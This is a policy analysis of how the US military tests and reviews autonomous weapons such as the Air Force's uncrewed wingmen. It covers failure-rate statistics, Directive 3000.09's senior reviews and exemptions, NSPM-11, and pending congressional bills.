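Rare failures are hard to test for because most tests will not produce one. Suppose every flight has the same chance of failure, p. The chance of completing n flights without a failure is then (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is high, a long run of successes is unlikely. Statisticians often look for the value of p at which the chance of such a run is only 5%, which is approximately:

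95% upper bound on the failure rate = 3 ÷ n

After 300 flights without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is 3 ÷ 300, or 1%. If the true rate were higher, there would have been at least a 95% chance of seeing a failure. The true rate could be far below 1%, but showing that would take more flights.

The table applies this to 150 CCAs, the minimum the Air Force has ordered, each assumed to fly once a month. The last column shows how many crashes a year the fleet would have if the failure rate equalled the bound.

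| Flights without a failure | Upper bound | Time needed to fly them | Crashes a year at the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 2 months | 18 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 20 months | 2 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 17 years | 0.2 |

Because CCAs will fly so little in peacetime, the Air Force will collect evidence about them slowly. A single failure in n flights raises the upper bound on the failure rate to about 4.7 ÷ n, so it takes around 470 flights to get the bound down to 1%. Even if the YFQ-42A's new autopilot had completed all 43 of its flights safely, the bound would have been about 7%.

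The rule also holds only if the test flights resemble real missions. Three hundred flights in clear weather reveal little about what happens when an enemy jams the radio. The risk of attacking the wrong target is even harder to estimate, because most flights offer no chance to make that mistake. If an airliner that looks like a bomber appears once in 100 flights, the software will encounter only about three in 300. Even if it identifies all three correctly, its true error rate for such airliners could be as high as 63%.

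Simulation can provide many more trials. A million simulated flights without a failure would give an upper bound of three in a million on the failure rate, but only for the conditions the engineers simulated. If the simulator contained the same wrong figure for the jet's weight as the autopilot, every flight might go perfectly. Testers can also create rare situations, for example by flying dozens of airliner-like tracks past the sensors. This gives much more evidence per flight, though only about dangers that somebody has thought of.

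Strictly speaking, each software update resets the count to zero, because the 300 successful flights tested the old version. If the Air Force updated the software every two months, the fleet in the table would complete only 300 flights on each version and could never get the bound below 1% from flights alone. In practice, engineers can carry over some evidence if the change is small and they can show which parts it affects. They can also repeat earlier tests and put the new version on a few jets first. Carrying over evidence is harder to justify for learned software, because retraining it to fix one fault can change its behaviour in unrelated situations.

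Run-time assurance also helps when software is updated. If the Air Force leaves the safety monitor and its backup controller unchanged while it updates everything else, it can keep adding to their existing test record. Both would still need new tests after any change to the jet's weight or handling, such as the addition of a new missile under the wing.

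## The rules on autonomous weapons and how they are changing

Directive 3000.09 requires the US military to test the autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons it covers under realistic conditions, including against an enemy who tries to defeat them. Some autonomous weapons also need approval from three of the Pentagon's most senior officials before development and again before use. The directive is department policy, not law, so the Pentagon's leaders can rewrite it without a vote in Congress. In June 2026 President Donald Trump ordered them to update it within 90 days. They had not published a new version by early December, so the 2023 version still applies as far as the public can tell.

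### Two reviews before a weapon enters service

The Department of Defense's current directive, *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), provides for two senior reviews, one before "formal development" and one before "fielding", meaning operational use. Formal development starts roughly when engineers have finished a preliminary design and reduced the main technical risks. Tests, exercises and experiments don't count as fielding, and laboratory research needs neither review. When the directive came out, Breaking Defense listed the CCA and the Navy's Sea Hunter among programmes that were still experimental. The CCA has since gone into production, so whether it needs a review is now a practical question.

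| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Who has to approve | The under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | The under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and sustainment, and the vice chairman |
| Human judgment | The design lets commanders and operators exercise it | Demonstrations have shown that the weapon, its training and its tactics let them exercise it |
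| Failures | The design makes them less likely and less harmful | Safety measures are in place, and someone monitors for changes that could cause failures |
| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests | Tests have covered realistic conditions and shown that engineers can quickly correct unwanted behaviour |
| Law | Lawyers have done a preliminary review | Lawyers have finished their review |

Before development, the officials also check that the weapon will keep its attacks within the intended time and area, and that the design accounts for risks to people and things that aren't targets. The directive sensibly requires quick corrections, and it also requires more tests after a change to make sure the critical safety features still work.

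Officials must review a weapon again if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures change so much that their earlier approval no longer covers it. If they had approved a drone that hunts radars at sea, a version that hunts radars near towns would clearly need a new review, but a version with a corrected fuel gauge would not. It is less clear whether retraining the target-recognition software on new data would require one, because the directive gives no measure of how large a change has to be.

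The deputy secretary of defense can waive both senior reviews "in cases of urgent military need", a phrase the directive does not define. Any official who would otherwise sign can request the waiver. The weapon must still pass its tests and a legal review, and must allow for human judgment.

### Weapons that need no senior review

The directive exempts four kinds of weapon from the senior reviews:

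- semi-autonomous weapons, provided they have no mode in which anyone intends them to work autonomously
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend crewed vehicles, ships or staffed bases against time-critical or saturation attacks, and fire only at objects
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles or vessels on operations, and fire only at objects
- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-physical force against objects, such as some kinds of electronic jamming

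These weapons still go through ordinary testing, legal review and purchasing. The Pentagon's purchasing rules are also supposed to require each programme to record why it considers a weapon exempt. A service that is unsure can ask a working group of officials from across the department, but the directive doesn't require this. In practice, the service that wants the weapon is usually the first to judge whether anyone more senior has to review it.

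### Two kinds of wingman

A CCA that fires only at targets its pilot has selected is semi-autonomous, so it needs no senior review as long as it has no autonomous attack mode. The Air Force has promised that a human will make every decision to release a weapon, which suggests that it expects to use this exemption.

The exemption depends on what the Air Force intends the jet to do, so a jet whose software could select its own targets might still qualify. If the service later added a mode intended for that purpose, it would be modifying a weapon that had never had a senior review, and the new version would need both reviews. A software change that takes engineers a few weeks could therefore require agreement from four senior officials, three at each stage. Commanders also may not use a weapon outside its exemption without approval.

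In another hypothetical case, an uncrewed wingman fires small interceptors at incoming missiles by itself, while a pilot watches and can stop it. This is a supervised autonomous weapon. The directive has included an exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles since 2023, and this wingman qualifies because it is defending an uncrewed vehicle, a person can intervene, and its targets are objects rather than people.

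The exemption is broader than this example. For crewed ships and bases, the directive covers "local defense to intercept" certain attacks, but the clause on uncrewed vehicles includes neither term. A service could argue that a wingman was also defending itself if it destroyed a radar that had just locked on to it, before any missile was launched. It is also unclear whether a crewed enemy fighter counts as an object. The Pentagon could fix both problems by limiting the exemption to incoming weapons.

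If the wingman fired an interceptor to protect the pilot's fighter, the exemption for crewed platforms would apply instead. That exemption allows a weapon on one platform to defend another, but only against time-critical or saturation attacks. A missile a few seconds from the fighter would probably count as a time-critical attack.

A single jet that did both jobs, attacking targets the pilot selected and defending itself automatically, would be harder to classify. It would have an autonomous mode, so it would not fit the exemption for semi-autonomous weapons. Its attacks on selected targets would not be self-defence, so they would not fit the exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles either. On a strict reading, the directive would require a senior review. The Air Force could argue that the interceptors and the attack missiles are separate weapons, each with its own exemption. The working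 group exists to answer questions like this, and the Air Force would do better to raise it before adding the interceptors.

### No requirement for a human in the loop

Both wingmen must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment", but that standard does not require a human in the loop. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) explains that a person can assess the surroundings and decide to deploy a weapon, which may then operate autonomously. A weapon with no human in or on the loop can comply with the directive if it passes the reviews. The United States does not ban such weapons, contrary to some news reports.

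Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that neither version of the directive makes clear what an "appropriate level" is or who decides. It also noted that the 2023 text replaced "shall" with "will", which sounds less like an obligation. A Pentagon official attributed this to the department's style guide. The change probably matters little, since the department enforces its own directive either way.

The objection about "appropriate" is more serious. A 2018 US government paper, quoted in the Congressional Research Service's primer, defends the word as deliberately flexible, so that the level of human judgment can differ even between functions of the same weapon. That is a good reason not to set one level for all weapons, but somebody still has to choose the level for each one. The senior reviews require high officials to do this, but only for weapons that are not exempt from review.

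### The overdue update

Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11) on 5 June 2026. Like the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, it is policy, but the Pentagon has to follow it because it comes from the president. The White House ordered an update to the directive within 90 days, a deadline that passed on 3 September, and a review every year after that. The Pentagon had left the first version of the directive largely unchanged for about a decade.

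No update has been published, probably because it is late. The Pentagon released both earlier versions, and a secret replacement would be awkward because officials often cite the policy to reassure the public. The Pentagon could still have finished an update and withheld it, and NSPM-11 separately called for a classified annex on sensitive issues.

NSPM-11 gives some idea of what the update might contain. It directs national security agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment, but also to test AI systems rigorously and make sure they are reliable and controllable. Commanders are to remain accountable. These aims are compatible in principle, but the memorandum leaves the Pentagon to decide which barriers are unnecessary.

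The memorandum does not mention human judgment over the use of force. It defines "controllability" as the ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed". A person on the loop can do that without approving any attack in advance. The Pentagon could therefore weaken the present standard and still satisfy this part of the memorandum, although the memorandum does not require it to do so.

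Outsiders disagree about what the update should change. Just Security argues for keeping the existing definitions and making them more precise. CSIS wants the Pentagon to treat the whole chain of targeting software as a weapon system, including programs that combine sensor data and select targets. The directive now excludes systems that are not weapons, so it may not cover software that only compiles a list of targets. The CSIS proposal would help when a pilot chooses from a list whose sources nobody has checked. But it could bring much ordinary office software into the review unless the Pentagon carefully defined which programs directly affect an attack.

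### What officials promise and what the rules allow

The Joint Staff revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026. Doctrine is official guidance on how forces should operate, so it is less binding than a directive and does not authorise any particular weapon. A new chapter on the future of targeting raises the idea of AI starting actions while people monitor it. The Pentagon did not announce the revision, and the only edition now public dates from 2018, according to NDTV.

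The revision also warns the military against relying too heavily on AI without human oversight, and an appendix on earlier attempts at automation states that automation can't replace human thinking. The revision says that relying on AI alone raises serious moral and legal problems that need unambiguous ethical guidelines, but it does not supply them. The overdue update to the directive would be an obvious place for them.

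A Pentagon official has given an assurance that a human is always in the loop for "critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. That is compatible with this chapter if the official was describing only the present. The "actions" in the doctrine also do not have to be attacks. For example, software might send a drone to take a second look at a suspicious vehicle and leave the decision to fire to a person.

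The Patriot and Aegis systems have modes in which they fire unless someone stops them. Even as a description of current practice, then, the official's statement can be accurate only if the official did not count that software as AI, or did not count shooting down a missile as a critical decision. The department's similar claim to NOTUS does not match the directive, which includes a procedure for approving weapons that select their own targets. Both statements may be sincere accounts of how commanders use most weapons today, but no rule requires the department to keep using them that way.

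After Trump met President Xi Jinping in November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement from the talks included this agreement, so it is a political promise at most. "Involved" could also mean anything from approving every shot to only switching the weapon on.

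### What Congress has passed and what it is considering

Congress has so far required the Pentagon to report on autonomous weapons but has not set limits on them. The proposals for fiscal 2027 would go further.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | What it does or would do |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2024 defence act, section 251 | Law | Makes the Pentagon tell the defence committees about any change to the directive within 30 days, and explain it |
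| Fiscal 2025 defence act, section 1066 | Law | Requires yearly reports, through 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons |
| Fiscal 2026 defence act, section 1061 | Law | Makes the Pentagon tell Congress about any waiver under the directive |
| Senate committee's fiscal 2027 defence bill | Proposal, stalled in the Senate | Would write the senior reviews into law and set out in more detail what human judgment requires |
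| House's fiscal 2027 defence bill | Proposal, passed by the House | Would tell the Pentagon to update the directive but leave it more discretion |

The waiver notice closes an important gap, because a deputy secretary could previously have skipped the reviews without Congress knowing. It doesn't let Congress block a waiver, and it doesn't cover exempt weapons, which need no waiver. The fiscal 2026 act also created a committee to prepare the department for much more advanced AI, according to LawAI. The deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs lead the committee, which must report to Congress by 31 January 2027. Both have central roles in the directive, so the report may be an early sign of how they want to change the directive.

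Congress took more interest in the issue after a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to require AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused to let its models be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. It argued that today's models are not reliable enough for such weapons. In February Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the company sued.

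This dispute showed that a company that accepts the phrase "any lawful use" agrees in advance to its technology being used in fully autonomous weapons, since no US law bans them. The dispute has little direct connection to uncrewed wingmen, because the Pentagon was not publicly known in April to be using Claude or any similar model inside an autonomous weapon.

Senator Mark Kelly introduced the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* on 4 June, the day before Trump signed NSPM-11. Kelly's bill would set requirements for human judgment when autonomous weapons use force. Four days later, Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed introduced the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, which would make it policy to maximise the use of autonomy and AI while adding requirements for review and verification. The Senate Armed Services Committee based its text largely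 on the Coons-Reed bill and took substantial parts of Kelly's, according to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026).

The committee's text would keep the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but make it more concrete. A weapon would have to let people supervise it, stop it and take manual control if it failed. It would also have to give operators adequate data and record how it selected targets. The text would also set up a central record of failures and near misses, and prohibit AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon.

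The record of near misses could be particularly useful. Two of the Navy's drone-boat accidents involved different companies, and a shared record would let one programme learn from another's mistakes. It would also help the Pentagon estimate how often operators notice errors, which is hard to do from the few accidents that become public.

Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) describes the text as essentially a ban on lethal force "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment". This is weaker than the headline suggests because it would not require a human in the loop for every attack. A supervised weapon, or one that a commander has carefully confined to a small area, could still meet the standard. The text would mainly stop a future defence secretary from abolishing the reviews by rewriting a directive.

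The committee approved its bill by 18 votes to 9 in June, but an attempt to start debate in the full Senate failed in July. The House passed its own version by four votes in July. Staff from the two armed services committees are negotiating a compromise, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). If Congress doesn't pass one by 3 January 2027, both bills expire. Democrats won control of both chambers in November and Reed is in line to lead the Senate committee, so the proposals would have a good chance of returning, although a new bill would take months and Trump could veto it.

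### The planned Autonomous Warfare Command

The proposed Autonomous Warfare Command would bring the military's scattered drone efforts under one four-star officer. Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that a memo of 30 November set a goal of reaching initial operations by 1 October 2027. The Pentagon intends to send Trump its choice of commander by 7 January.

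The president can create a combatant command under existing law, but the Senate would have to confirm its commander. The independent powers over budgets and purchasing that Hegseth wants may need new legislation, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. The Senate committee's bill would permit a similar command with more limited purchasing powers. If Congress does not help, the defence secretary could delegate powers he already has, according to the November memo. He may have to, since Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* described support for the command in the defence bill as shaky.

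For now, the individual services are likely to keep most of the funding and purchasing, so the Air Force will probably continue to run the CCA programme and the Navy its MUSVs. The new command could still affect human control by deciding how forces train and which kinds of autonomy they ask industry to build. The memo describes the command's mission in terms of speed, cost and scale. Those are reasonable goals for a command meant to get more drones into use, but they give its leaders little reason to argue for a slow review.

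The directive already applies to combatant commands, so creating this command would not by itself loosen the rules. Its commander would need the same approvals as any other commander to use a weapon not covered by an exemption.

### Faster weapons and faster approvals

The first argument for speed is competition. Trump's memorandum describes competitors that deploy autonomous technology with little regard for human oversight, and senior US officials have said they may have to develop lethal autonomous weapons if those competitors do. Delay can also lead to deaths, because a reliable defence against drones cannot protect a base under attack while it is still held up by paperwork.

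Hegseth has already applied this argument to counter-drone defences. In a memo signed on 28 September, he told commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a system, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. Legal reviews of counter-drone weapons should take no more than 10 days once lawyers have the information they need, and anyone who rejects a request has to sign an explanation. The memo sets policy and does not change the rules on when troops may use the weapons. It should reduce pointless delays, but if only refusals need an explanation, busy officials will find it easier to approve requests.

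Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) argued for safeguards in a letter to Hegseth on 12 June, asking what the Pentagon would do to limit the risks if its update sped up fielding, compressed testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgment. He warned that weaker safeguards risk "friendly fire and civilian harm" (DefenseScoop, 2026). The letter can't make the Pentagon change its policy, but his concern has a solid basis in the Patriot shootdowns, in which the weapons hit forces they were supposed to protect.

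There is also some evidence that the Pentagon does not fully follow its existing guidance. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), GAO surveyed officials from 10 military AI projects for a report published in October. Four said their requirements did not match the department's principles for responsible AI. Three did not know whether anyone would monitor their systems continuously after deployment. The office that helps staff apply the principles had filled only three of its 10 posts.

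The survey covered a small share of more than 300 projects. Some of those surveyed were at an early stage and not all were weapons, so it can't show how often autonomous weapons break the rules. But before a weapon is fielded, officials in a senior review must confirm, among other things, that it will be monitored after deployment, and a project that has not planned for this is unlikely to be ready. The Senate committee wants to give the Pentagon's operational test office more responsibility for autonomous weapons, but the administration has proposed cutting the office's budget by two-thirds, which would make the extra work difficult.

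Much of the disagreement comes from confusing how soon a weapon can be introduced with how quickly it can fire. The Pentagon can introduce a weapon sooner by shortening its reviews, but this does not change how long an operator takes to approve a shot. Removing the operator's approval lets the weapon fire sooner, but under the present directive it can also delay the weapon's introduction, because most autonomous weapons need senior approval. Arguments for getting drones to troops quickly therefore do not justify letting the drones choose their own targets.

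The Pentagon could speed up the reviews without lowering the standard, for example by hiring more people to prepare the evidence and setting deadlines for the officials who sign. Cutting the tests would be much riskier, because rare failures may appear only after thousands of flights.
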